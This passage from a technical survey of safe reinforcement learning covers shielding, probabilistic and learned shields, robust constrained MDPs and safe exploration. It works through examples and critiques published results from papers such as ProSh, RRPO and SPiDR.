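In the two-route example with $p = 0.05$, a collision needs a budget of 1 and a safe arrival needs none. Taking the short route with probability $x$ gives an expected next budget of $0.1x$, so the shield accepts any $x$ up to 0.5, as does the linear program. In the 1,000-step example, an action with a risk of 0.001 requires $0.001 + 0.999\,y' \le y$, where $y'$ is the budget left if nothing goes wrong. Starting from a budget of 0.05, the agent can take 51 such actions. After that it has to take the risk-free alternative,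 so its total risk is just under 5%, compared with 63% under the fixed threshold.

The budget also avoids Heck and colleagues' impossibility result, because the agent has to divide it between the rooms before one is selected at random. With a budget of 0.5, the agent can assign 1 to room one and 0 to room two, the reverse, or 0.5 to each. Whichever room it enters, the shield already has the budget assigned to the other. This allowed Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues to prove that their shield admits all safe policies and no others, under mild technical assumptions. When $p = 0$, the budget stays at zero, and the shield permits only actions that keep the agent inside the original safe set.

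### What the guarantee assumes

All of these proofs require a correct model of whatever affects safety. Building a shield for a hard constraint requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a probabilistic shield also requires their probabilities. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, any behaviour outside the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, since no strategy can guarantee safety against events that its model excludes. The theorem therefore no longer applies if the water tank leaks. Designers seldom know the exact probabilities, so Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues also build shields from sampled transitions, but the guarantee then holds only with high confidence.

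The shield also depends on correctly identifying the agent's current state. Pranger and Könighofer's software requires the user to supply a function that translates each observation into a state of the abstraction. If a camera error places the car in D when it is in B, the shield applies the list of permitted actions for D and may allow an unsafe action, even if the safe set is sound.

Finally, a shield must always permit at least one action. The proof that it does assumes that the agent starts in the safe set and that the model stays accurate. Outside the safe set, the agent must still act, even if every action is too risky. When no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits the least risky ones. That is sensible, but it makes the threshold a preference in such states, not a hard limit. For example, if every route out of a flooded warehouse has a collision risk of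 0.2, a shield with a threshold of 0.001 will permit a risk 200 times the threshold.

### Experiments in MiniGridSafe

Shielding has been studied more than it has been used, largely because building the model takes expertise in a specialised language. Pranger and Könighofer tried to make this easier with TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields and attaches them to standard learning software, and MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents. MiniGridSafe automatically generates the formal model for each grid world.

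In the first demonstration, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. Besides its usual slips to either side, it has a fixed 0.1 probability of sliding in the direction a tile tilts. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava. The researchers trained agents with a shield at a risk threshold of 0.01, with a shield at 0.001, and with no shield, and averaged five runs of each. With either shield, the agent stayed away from the lava and reached a high reward early with only a few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

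In the other demonstration, an opponent patrols a fixed route, and the agent has to reach the goal without being caught. The researchers set the threshold to 0.0 and computed the shield as if the opponent might always make the most dangerous move. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught, and lost 0.01 per step. With the shield, it quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. Without the shield, it never learned to avoid the opponent, its reward stayed low, and the number of captures rose steadily.

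So a shield can speed up learning as well as prevent harm, because the agent no longer has to learn which moves are fatal by failing repeatedly. The few violations on the slippery floor are expected with positive thresholds, since a permitted action can still go wrong and the risks add up over many steps.

These are favourable conditions, however. The software generated each model from the environment, so the model was correct by construction. The shielded agent was compared only with an unshielded one, and a comparison with CPO or a Lagrangian method would have been more informative. TempestPy lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small problems, as its designers acknowledge.

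### Shields that learn instead of using a full model

Several groups have tried to keep the shield and drop the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. A short logic program encodes facts such as "a cell with a pedestrian in it is unsafe" and computes the probability that an action is safe. The shield then reweights the policy:

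$$\pi^+(a|s) = \frac{P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{\sum_b P(\text{safe}|s,b)\,\pi(b|s)}.$$

Because the whole expression is differentiable, the agent can learn through it with any standard policy-gradient method.

Reweighting is much weaker than blocking. In the two-route example, the short route is safe with probability 0.9 and the long one with probability 1. Reweighting lowers a robot's chance of taking the short route only from 50% to 47%, or from 99% to 98.9%. An agent with a strong enough preference can override the shield, unless an action's probability of being safe is exactly zero. The method also usually looks only one or a few steps ahead, so in the circuit example it may treat "fast" in B as safe.

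Probabilistic Option Shielding, which Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, lengthens the view. Its agent chooses among options, which are pre-programmed stretches of behaviour such as "drive to the next junction on the left". A critic learns the probability that a whole option runs its course safely. After each observed step, the critic moves its estimate for the current state $s$ and option $o$ towards

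$$P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\big[\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,\hat P(\text{safe}|s',o)\big],$$

where $\beta_o(s')$ is the probability that the option ends in the next state $s'$ (unrelated to the risk bound $\beta$ above). The one-step safety signal still comes from the logic program, and the agent learns the rest from experience, without a transition model.

Ascari and colleagues tested it in LogiCity, a simulated town where pedestrians occupy the shortest route to the goal during school hours. On the smaller of two maps, the vehicle also has inertia, so with probability 0.3 it repeats its previous move regardless of the agent's action. The one-step shield and the option shield both learned to reach the goal on this map. The option shield had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when its critic learned along with the policy, and 98% fewer when the critic was pretrained. Compared with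 a Lagrangian agent using the same options, the reductions were 80% and 99%. On the larger map, the pretrained version had almost no violations, and the version whose critic learned online had 83% fewer than the Lagrangian agent. These figures are averages over ten runs with correct rules and noise-free sensors. Pretraining the critic also requires earlier experience, and whether collecting it is harmless depends on where it is collected.

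The accompanying theorem proves only that the true safety probability of an option is the unique solution of the critic's equation, and that repeated exact updates reach it in finitely many rounds if the option always ends within a fixed time. It does not bound how often the shielded agent breaks the rule, even with a perfect critic. The critic estimates safety only until the option ends, so an option that ends in state C of the circuit counts as safe. Nothing limits the harm from the critic's errors either, because an option wrongly rated as safe keeps its full weight.

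ProSh keeps more of the original guarantee. In *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), the agent carries a budget of expected cost, and a learned critic estimates the lowest future cost after each action. If the agent's proposed mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest until the expected cost fits. In the two-route example with a budget of 0.05, a robot that always proposes the short route takes it half the time if the critic correctly estimates the route's cost at 0.1. If the critic estimates the cost at 0.02, the shield allows every short trip, and the collision rate is twice the limit.

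Their main theorem puts a ceiling on such errors. If the critic's estimate is off by at most $\Delta$ for every state and action, and the starting budget $x_0$ is at least the estimated minimum cost, then

$$J_c(\pi) \le x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 loosens the limit by 2 units of cost. To keep the excess below 0.05, the error would have to stay below 0.00025 in every state, including those the agent has rarely visited. The bound holds throughout training but is loosest at the beginning, when the critic is least accurate. Even a perfect critic would not make it a hard constraint, because it bounds only the expected cost and the theory assumes a positive limit.

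Without a model, the shield also loses some reward. The budget shield for known probabilities lets the agent assign more of its budget to the outcomes where taking risks brings the most reward. ProSh instead sets the next state's budget to that state's estimated minimum cost plus a surplus that is the same for every possible next state. This makes no difference when each action has only one outcome, and the proof that ProSh can reach the best constrained reward covers only such deterministic environments.

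Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each. The cost limit was 5 on the Goal tasks and 10 on the others. ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit throughout training on the hopper and running-animal tasks, and after a short initial phase on the circling tasks. Most of the competing methods exceeded their limits. On the Goal tasks, ProSh kept its average cost at or below the limit, though individual runs sometimes went over, and it earned less reward than CPO. Saute RL's budget method was even safer on the Goal tasks but achieved almost nothing. The paper describes some of ProSh's results as "absolute safety", meaning an average cost below 10, but a policy can meet that standard and still violate the safety rule in every episode.

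### What blocking does to reward and learning

Whether a shield reduces reward depends on the constraint. In the two-route example, a strict shield earns 6 per trip, while the best policy under a limit of 0.05 earns 8. The ProSh paper gives a similar example as a reason to prefer budgets over classical shielding. That objection is fair when the rule is a limit on average cost. Under a hard constraint, 6 is the best reward available, so the shield does not reduce it.

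A shield can also reduce reward more than the safety rule requires. A post-shield that interferes as little as possible overrides the agent only at the last moment and chooses the substitute action without regard to the task. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this by placing obstacles on the path of an agent that had already learned a route across a small grid. Without a shield, the agent drove into the obstacles. A plain shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" prevented the collisions, but the agent stopped at the obstacles and never reached its destination.

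Their predictive shield looks further ahead. It is used with an agent trained with Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns the value of each action from both real experience and experience simulated in a learned model. At each step, the shield checks whether the agent's preferred policy stays safe for the next $N$ steps. If it does, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the shield makes a temporary copy of the action values for all nearby states and improves the copy through simulated moves, correcting unsafe ones as it would in reality. The agent takes one step using the improved values, and the process repeats. The agent's choices remain partly random so that it can escape loops, and the shield checks those moves too.

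Jin and colleagues measured how many steps the agent took relative to the shortest safe route and how much computation time it used per step. In the gate test, a gate on the learned route stays closed until the third time step.

| Method | Obstacles: relative length | Seconds per step | Gate: relative length | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shield | never arrives | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
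| Predictive, $N=0$ | never arrives | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Predictive, $N=1$ | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Predictive, $N=2$ | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |
| Dyna-Q, retrained | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |

Looking one step further ahead was enough to find a way around the obstacles without retraining. The plain shield did best at the gate, but only because it waited in front of the gate, which happened to open soon. Prediction took more than a second of computing time per step, which is slow for a grid of at most 49 cells, and this time grows with the horizon.

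As with any other shield, safety in this design comes from a fallback controller and a model that the designer supplies. Prediction only improves the choice among safe actions. Jin and colleagues derive optimality only for static surroundings, a complete model and a long enough horizon. Moving obstacles are harder to handle. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells three steps ahead, which is more than half of their largest grid, and a shield that must rule out every collision would have to keep the agent away from all 25.

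## The view that a policy must be safe under the worst plausible model

A linear program or a policy trained in a simulator depends on a correct model, just as a shield does. Researchers in robust planning therefore plan for a set of plausible models.

### How a model error becomes a violation

In the two-route example, suppose the designer estimates the short route's collision probability at 0.05 when it is really 0.1. With a limit of 0.05, the best policy under this estimate takes the short route on every trip, so the robot collides at twice the permitted rate. A Lagrangian method trained in a simulator with the same error does no better, because the measured collision rate never exceeds the limit and the multiplier stays at zero.

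In longer tasks, much smaller errors can do the same damage. Let $\hat P$ be the designer's model, $P^*$ the real environment, and $V_c(s)$ the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards under $\hat P$. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, base their safety argument on a standard identity, which in this report's notation reads

$$J_c^{P^*}(\pi) - J_c^{\hat P}(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(P^*(s'|s_t,a_t) - \hat P(s'|s_t,a_t)\big)\, V_c(s')\Big],$$

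where the expectation runs over the real environment. Each term swaps one modelled transition for a real one and measures the change in expected future cost.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Suppose it is at most $\eta$ for every state and action (this $\eta$ is unrelated to the remaining budget of earlier sections). If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, then $V_c$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so moving $\eta$ of probability changes the expected future cost by at most $\eta\, c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The weights $\gamma^{t+1}$ add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

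$$\big|J_c^{P^*}(\pi) - J_c^{\hat P}(\pi)\big| \le \frac{\gamma\,\eta\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 9.9. Keeping it below 0.05 would require every transition distribution to be correct to within about five parts in a million.

The real cost can come close to this bound. Suppose that under the model the robot stays in a harmless state for ever, while in reality it has a 0.001 chance per step of getting stuck somewhere that costs 1 on every later step. Its modelled cost is zero and its real cost is about 9.0. If a run ends at its first violation, $V_c$ never exceeds 1 and the bound drops to $\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$, or about 0.1, which is still twice the limit in the two-route example.

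A hard constraint, like a strict shield, can survive wrong probabilities but not a dangerous transition that is missing from the model.

### Uncertainty sets and rectangularity

An uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is the collection of transition probabilities that the designer considers possible. A robust CMDP asks for the policy with the best worst-case reward among those that respect the cost limit under every model in the set:

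$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J^P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_c^P(\pi) \le d.$$

One can imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the model. The opponent picks once to lower the reward and once to raise the cost, and may pick a different model each time.

Designers usually build the set of plausible models as a ball around a nominal model, their best single estimate. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, consider balls defined by total variation, chi-squared distance and KL divergence. The choice of distance affects whether a policy can satisfy a hard constraint. If a collision is one of the model's states, a total-variation ball of any positive radius contains models in which every action has a small chance of causing one, so no policy can satisfy a hard constraint over the whole ball. KL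 and chi-squared balls exclude any transition to which the nominal model gives probability zero. This keeps the problem solvable, but it assumes that the nominal model includes every transition that could cause a collision.

Most work also assumes rectangularity, which means the opponent chooses the error for each state and action separately. Under this assumption, knowing that the tiles in one aisle are slippery doesn't help predict whether the tiles in the next aisle are. A weaker version, s-rectangularity, lets the errors of different actions in the same state depend on each other but keeps the errors in different states independent.

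Without some such assumption, even evaluating a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this with an agent that has no choices. It moves around a network of one-way roads and earns a reward only at home. The opponent sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads into each place must sum to one, as must those on the roads out. The opponent does the most harm by sending the agent through every other place once before it returns home. Deciding whether the network allows such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

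### Worst-case value iteration

With a rectangular set, the opponent's problem splits into small pieces. The worst-case cost of a policy satisfies

$$V_c(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V_c(s')\Big],$$

which is the ordinary Bellman equation with an extra maximisation for each state and action. Value iteration starts from $V_c = 0$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of $\gamma$.

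For a total-variation ball, the opponent solves the inner maximisation by moving $\eta$ of probability from the lowest-cost outcomes to the worst state. Suppose an action leads to an empty aisle with probability 0.9 and a crowded one with probability 0.1. The expected future costs are 0 for the empty aisle, 2 for the crowded one and 10 for the worst state anywhere. The nominal expectation is 0.2. With $\eta = 0.05$, the opponent moves 0.05 from the empty aisle to the worst state, which raises the expectation to $0.1 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 10 = 0.7$.

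Without a constraint, the same recursion finds the best robust policy if it also chooses an action at each state. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) proves that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, runs in strongly polynomial time for sets based on the $L_1$ distance (twice the total variation) or the $L_\infty$ distance (the largest single error). This means that the number of arithmetic steps does not grow with the number of digits in the probabilities. The paper also gives hardness results for other integer values of $p$.

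In the two-route example, suppose the designer knows only that the collision probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2. A robot that takes the short route on a share $x$ of its trips has a worst-case cost of $0.2x$, so $x$ can be at most 0.25. The average reward is then $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 6 = 7$, compared with 8 when the designer knows the probability is 0.1. If the true probability is 0.05, the robot could have taken the short route every time and earned 10. If it is 0.2, 7 is the highest average reward the constraint allows.

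### Why strong duality can fail

The penalty methods relied on strong duality, which holds in ordinary CMDPs whenever some policy is strictly feasible. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-state environment to show that strong duality can fail in robust CMDPs.

Picture a robot that earns 1 for each step at its workbench and must also visit an inspection point. At the bench it can stay or try to leave, and an attempt fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From the inspection point it always returns to the bench. The discount factor is 0.5, and the discounted number of visits must reach a set minimum even in the worst case. (This is a cost limit in another form, with a cost of 1 for every step spent elsewhere.)

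Ma and colleagues set the minimum at 1 and report a gap of 21/22, but no policy can meet that minimum. When three attempts in four fail, even a robot that always tries collects only 2/9 of a visit. Their construction does produce a gap with an achievable minimum, such as 1/9:

| Policy at the bench | Worst-case reward | Worst-case visits |
|---|---|---|
| Never try | 2 | 0 |
| Always try | 1.455 | 0.222 |
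| Try with probability 0.47 | 1.700 | 0.111 |

The last row shows the best policy that meets the minimum. The dual value is 1.727, halfway between the rewards in the first two rows, which leaves a duality gap of 0.027. At the best multiplier, about 2.45, "never" and "always" tie, and every policy in between has a lower penalised reward. In the ordinary two-route example, the mixtures tied with the two extremes.

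The proof for ordinary CMDPs averages two policies' occupancy measures and finds a policy that reproduces the average. That policy depends on the transition probabilities. To reproduce the average of "never" and "always", the robot must try with probability 0.42 if attempts mostly succeed and 0.47 if they mostly fail. The reward is lowest when attempts mostly succeed, because the robot then spends the least time at its bench, and the number of visits is lowest when they mostly fail. No single probability reproduces the average in both cases.

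A robot that tosses a coin once at the start of each run, and then always tries or never tries, reproduces both. It meets the minimum, earns 1.727 and closes the gap. In 2024, Zhengfei Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality by allowing such policies. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, because the usual definition has the policy randomise afresh at each step. The objection is fair as a matter of definition, but a designer whose robot can remember one coin toss has little reason to refuse the extra reward.

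A duality gap invalidates the usual proof that primal-dual algorithms succeed, but it does not prove that they fail, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Some version of these algorithms might still converge to the best policy.

### RRPO

The paper's own algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), has no multiplier. It adapts an earlier method, CRPO, which improves reward when the policy meets its limits and otherwise tries to reduce a violation. Near the boundary, CRPO tends to switch back and forth between the two without keeping track of the best acceptable policy it has found.

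RRPO keeps that record by treating reward as one more constraint, with a target that rises during training. In each round it estimates the worst-case reward and worst-case costs of the current policy, and then does one of three things:

1. If the policy is within a tolerance $\delta$ of every limit and of the reward target, RRPO stores it and resets the target to its reward.
2. If the policy breaks a limit by more than $\delta$, RRPO takes a step that improves the violated constraint.
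3. If only the reward falls short, RRPO takes a step that improves reward.

The published pseudocode leaves the policy unchanged in the first case, so an implementation presumably needs to raise the target a little further for learning to continue.

After $T$ rounds, the stored policy's worst-case reward is within order $1/\sqrt{T} + c$ of the best possible, where $c$ is the largest total-variation distance between any two models in the set. The constraint violation has a bound of the same order. More training shrinks only the first term. An earlier version of the theorem omitted $c$, and Ma and colleagues corrected it after a discussion with other researchers during open review. The correction matters for safety because the policy may exceed its limit by an amount proportional to the uncertainty it is supposed to withstand. The proof also assumes accurate worst-case estimates and that every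 policy keeps visiting every state, even under its worst model.

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a 4-by-6 grid. Entering a blocked cell or stepping off the edge had a cost of 1, and the limit was 0.2. Moves were reliable in training, but in the test the agent sometimes slipped. CRPO learned the shortest path, which runs close to the blocked cells, while RRPO learned a longer and safer one. In the second experiment, an underpowered car had to climb out of a valley, with a cost for every step above a speed of 0.06. Both methods learned to reach the goal at normal gravity. When the researchers raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO's policy had a much lower cost than CRPO's.

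These two results show the benefit of planning for uncertainty, which CRPO does not do. They are weak evidence about multipliers, because neither RRPO nor CRPO uses them. A more relevant third test compared RRPO with a robust primal-dual method on a simulated running animal with an energy limit. RRPO stayed within the limit and got more reward than the primal-dual method. A robust method that ignored the limit got the most reward but exceeded the limit. The test covered only one environment, and with a gap as small as 0.027 in the worked example, other differences between the algorithms could easily account for the result.

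### Mirror descent against a learned opponent

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the multipliers and train the opponent alongside the policy. The algorithm improves the policy by mirror descent, which balances progress on the objective against KL divergence from the current policy. It then updates the transition probabilities to make the outcome worse, keeping them inside the uncertainty set, and finally adjusts the multipliers.

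With exact values and gradients, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, or exponentially if the objective includes an entropy bonus. With values estimated from samples, the rate is $1/T^{1/3}$, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

Bossens and Nitanda assume that for every model in the set some policy is strictly feasible, and they state that this implies a zero duality gap. The implication holds for each model taken alone but can fail for the set as a whole. In the workbench example, a robot that always tries collects at least twice the required visits under every model, so the assumption is met, yet the duality gap is not zero. Any claim that the method reaches the best policy within the limits therefore needs an argument that does not rely on a zero gap.

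Their opponent is also weaker than the one in the definition above, because at a given multiplier it picks one model to worsen the weighted sum of reward and cost, not a separate model for each. This seems a reasonable simplification if safety is the main concern, because with a large multiplier the model worst for the sum is close to the one worst for cost. In the experiments, the method achieved higher penalised return than robust versions of PPO-Lagrangian and of an earlier mirror-descent algorithm, in both worst-case and average tests. Penalised return merges reward and cost into one number, so a higher score does not show that the policy kept to its limits.

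### What the agent must remember, and how much data it needs

RRPO and the mirror-descent method both search among policies that depend only on the current state. Such policies are sufficient in ordinary CMDPs, but Ganguly and Ghosh show that they may not be in robust CMDPs, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular.

In their example, a run first passes at random through one of two rooms, one giving a point of reward and the other a point of safety. In a final room the agent chooses which kind of point to collect, and it needs at least one safety point on average. An agent that remembers its first room chooses the other kind of point, so every run ends with one of each. Suppose an agent without memory knows only that the chance of each room is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the worst case it reaches the final room with 0.4 safety points on average, so it must choose safety there with probability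 0.6. Its worst-case reward is then $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$, compared with 1 for the agent that remembers.

Ganguly and Ghosh prove that the agent does not need its whole history if the outstanding requirement is added to the state, much as Saute RL adds the remaining budget. Their algorithm, robust constrained value iteration, samples every state and action many times in a simulator to estimate the nominal model. It then works backwards from the last step, solving a small constrained problem at each point.

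The algorithm needs on the order of $|S||A|H^5/\epsilon^2$ samples to come within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case reward while missing the requirement by at most $\epsilon$. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $H$ is the length of a run. They describe this as the first such guarantee for robust CMDPs that does not assume access to a ready-made policy optimiser. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 128 billion samples before constants and logarithmic factors, and doubling the length of a run multiplies this by 32.

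The theorem takes the radius of the uncertainty set as given. More samples make the estimate of the set's centre more precise, but they don't determine the radius, because they all come from the simulator rather than the real environment.

### From simulation to hardware

Engineers who train robots in simulation usually handle model error by domain randomisation. They randomly vary properties such as friction, mass and motor strength during training, so that the policy has to work across many versions of the simulator. The cost limit normally applies to the average over these versions, so a policy can meet it in simulation and still exceed the limit in the real world.

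As and colleagues construct a case in which domain randomisation produces an unsafe policy although every simulator is nearly right. One action leads to a costly state with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in all the simulators and $\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon$ in reality, and they set the cost limit so that the action just meets it in simulation. A policy trained with domain randomisation takes this action because it earns more reward, and exceeds the limit on deployment, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Varying the parameters more widely may not help. In their simulated race-car task, extending the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make the transferred policy safe.

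Their method, SPiDR, makes the costs pessimistic. If an upper bound on the effect of model error is part of the cost during training, a policy that meets the limit in simulation also meets it in reality. Nobody can compute that bound without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses a proxy. At each step it asks several randomised simulators for the next state, measures the variance $v(s,a)$ of their answers, and trains on the cost

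$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight and not a Lagrange multiplier. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree. Eight simulators were enough in the tests, and the extra computing time was small.

The researchers trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on two real machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal past obstacles, with five trials per policy. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow velocity commands, with ten trials per policy. The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 for every step on which a joint came too close to the end of its range. SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit on both machines. Domain randomisation also met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real machines.

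SPiDR's caution did little harm to its task performance. On the Go1, its performance dropped about as much between simulation and reality as domain randomisation's did, and on the race car it scored higher because the less cautious policies overshot the goal. RAMU, a robust method that trains on a single nominal simulator, followed the commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. As and colleagues point out that RAMU might have done better with domain randomisation added, so the comparison is only weak evidence against worst-case methods in general.

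In six further tasks, the researchers trained in one simulator and tested in another. SPiDR met the limit in all six, while domain randomisation met it in none. For the race car, the training simulator left out tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics that the test simulator included. SPiDR was the only method to stay within the limit there.

This is the most direct evidence that pessimism about the model can prevent real violations, but it has two limitations. First, the cost limits are positive and apply to average cost, so a policy that meets them may still push its joints into the forbidden range on some steps, and five or ten trials are too few to establish a small violation rate. Second, the recommended procedure for setting $\lambda$ starts with a large value on the real robot and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first deployment is safe if the starting value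 is large enough, but the final value depends on measurements from the environment that the method is supposed to handle without having seen it.

The proxy can also miss errors that the simulators share. If every version of the simulator omits the same loose cable, they may all predict the same wrong next state. The theorem behind the proxy therefore assumes that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulated ones.

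### Whether the worst case is too cautious, and who chooses the set

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that the worst case hardly ever happens. The objection is stronger for rectangular uncertainty sets, because they allow the worst value at every state at once. Suppose a route passes 20 junctions, and the designer has estimated the collision risk at each from separate data as 0.002, give or take 0.001. The expected number of collisions is 0.04, within a limit of 0.05. With a rectangular set, the worst case puts all 20 risks at 0.003, which gives 0.06 and rules the route out. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed, the chance that the true total exceeds 0.05 is less than one in ten thousand.

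Errors with a common cause can raise the same problem. Grand-Clément describes an environment in which one unknown parameter governs two states, and the worst value for the agent in one state is the best in the other. The parameter has only one value, but a rectangular opponent uses the worst one in each state. Sets that rule this out are more realistic, but in general they bring back the NP-hardness that rectangularity was introduced to avoid. Researchers have proposed compromises. One of them, named after the saying that lightning does not strike twice, limits how many parts of the model can go wrong together.

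Part of the caution also comes from using policies that do not learn. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent does not know which. The best policy that depends only on the current state keeps choosing at random forever. An agent that tries one action, sees where it leads and then sticks with the better one gets a return of 4.29 instead of 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. This works because the bad state simply gives no reward. If the bad state were a collision, the agent would have to risk a collision to learn which action is better.

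On balance, the objection is strong against large rectangular sets under an average-cost limit, where the designer has already accepted some violations and gives up performance to guard against combinations that may never occur. It is much weaker under a hard constraint, where any model that could be true belongs in the set, however improbable it is.

The worst-case guarantee therefore depends on which models are in the set. Grand-Clément includes an exercise showing that, for sets built from data, the guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. Nothing is guaranteed if the true model lies outside the set. Ganguly and Ghosh assume the radius is known, and As and colleagues rely on the practitioner's knowledge of the system to choose the range of simulators. In the two-route example, a designer who narrows the interval from 0.05–0.2 to 0.05–0.1 raises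 the robot's reward from 7 to 8 without learning anything new about the route. The person who sets the interval often also wants the robot to perform well, so it would be sensible to have someone else set it, and to fix it before anyone sees how each choice affects the reward.

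## Can constraints hold while the agent is still learning?

Robust planners need data to decide which models of the environment are plausible, but an agent that gathers this data by acting may violate its constraint before it knows which actions are dangerous. Researchers who train in simulators, as Wagner and colleagues do, accept violations there and judge only the finished policy. Others want agents to keep learning after they leave the simulator. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) therefore require every training episode to stay within the cost limit, though they accept poor performance while the agent learns.

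### Two routes without labels

Suppose the robot in the two-route example faces two doors, A and B. One leads to the short route, which has a collision probability of 0.1, and the other to the long route, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it picks A with probability $q$ on its first trip, its collision risk is $0.1q$ if A is the short route and $0.1(1-q)$ if B is. No value of $q$ makes both risks zero. The robot has no data to learn from before its first trip, so a better learning algorithm would not help.

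The robot's best option is to toss a coin, which gives a risk of 0.05 whichever route is bad. This meets an expected-cost limit of 0.05 only because the robot already knows that one route is harmless and the other has a risk of 0.1. If the bad route's risk could be as high as 1, the coin toss's risk could be as high as 0.5. The robot could also stay at the depot, provided it knows that standing still is safe.

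*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* points out that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot avoid violations while exploring an unknown CMDP, because it cannot know that an action is unsafe before trying it. Zero violation during learning therefore requires prior knowledge.

Several kinds of prior knowledge can keep an agent within its constraints while it learns. In the example, a label on one door would be enough, because the robot could then start with a policy it knows to be safe. With a model of the possible transitions, a shield can block dangerous actions from the first step onward. If the designer knows how smoothly the environment varies, the agent can infer the danger of an untried action from similar ones it has tried. Records made by careful operators, together with a description of the rule, can also replace some trial and error.

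### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proved that one safe policy is enough to keep every training episode within an expected-cost limit, with high probability. Their agent starts with a policy $\pi_0$ whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit $d$. It doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. Before each episode, their algorithm, OptPess-LP, does the following:

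1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. It makes the cost estimates pessimistic by adding $(1+H|S|)\sqrt{Z/N(s,a)}$ to each. Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $|S|$ the number of states, $N(s,a)$ the number of times the agent has tried the action at that step, and $Z$ a term that grows slowly with the planned number of episodes.
3. It adds a larger bonus of the same form to the reward estimates, so that rarely tried actions look attractive.
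4. If the pessimistic cost of $\pi_0$ is still at or above $(d+c_0)/2$, it runs $\pi_0$. Otherwise it solves a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most $d$, and runs that.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic cost of every policy is at least its true cost throughout learning, so every policy the algorithm runs meets the limit.

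The two-route example shows how an agent can explore under such a rule. Suppose a label identifies B as the long route, and the robot knows nothing about A except that a collision costs 1. It can take A on 5% of its trips and meet the limit of 0.05 even if A always ends in a collision. After 100 trips through A with 10 collisions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.22 on the risk, so the robot can take A on 22% of trips. After 10,000 trips through A with 1,000 collisions, the bound is about 0.11 and the robot can take A on 45% of trips, close to the optimal 50%. OptPess-LP needs wider bounds because they must hold in all episodes at once.

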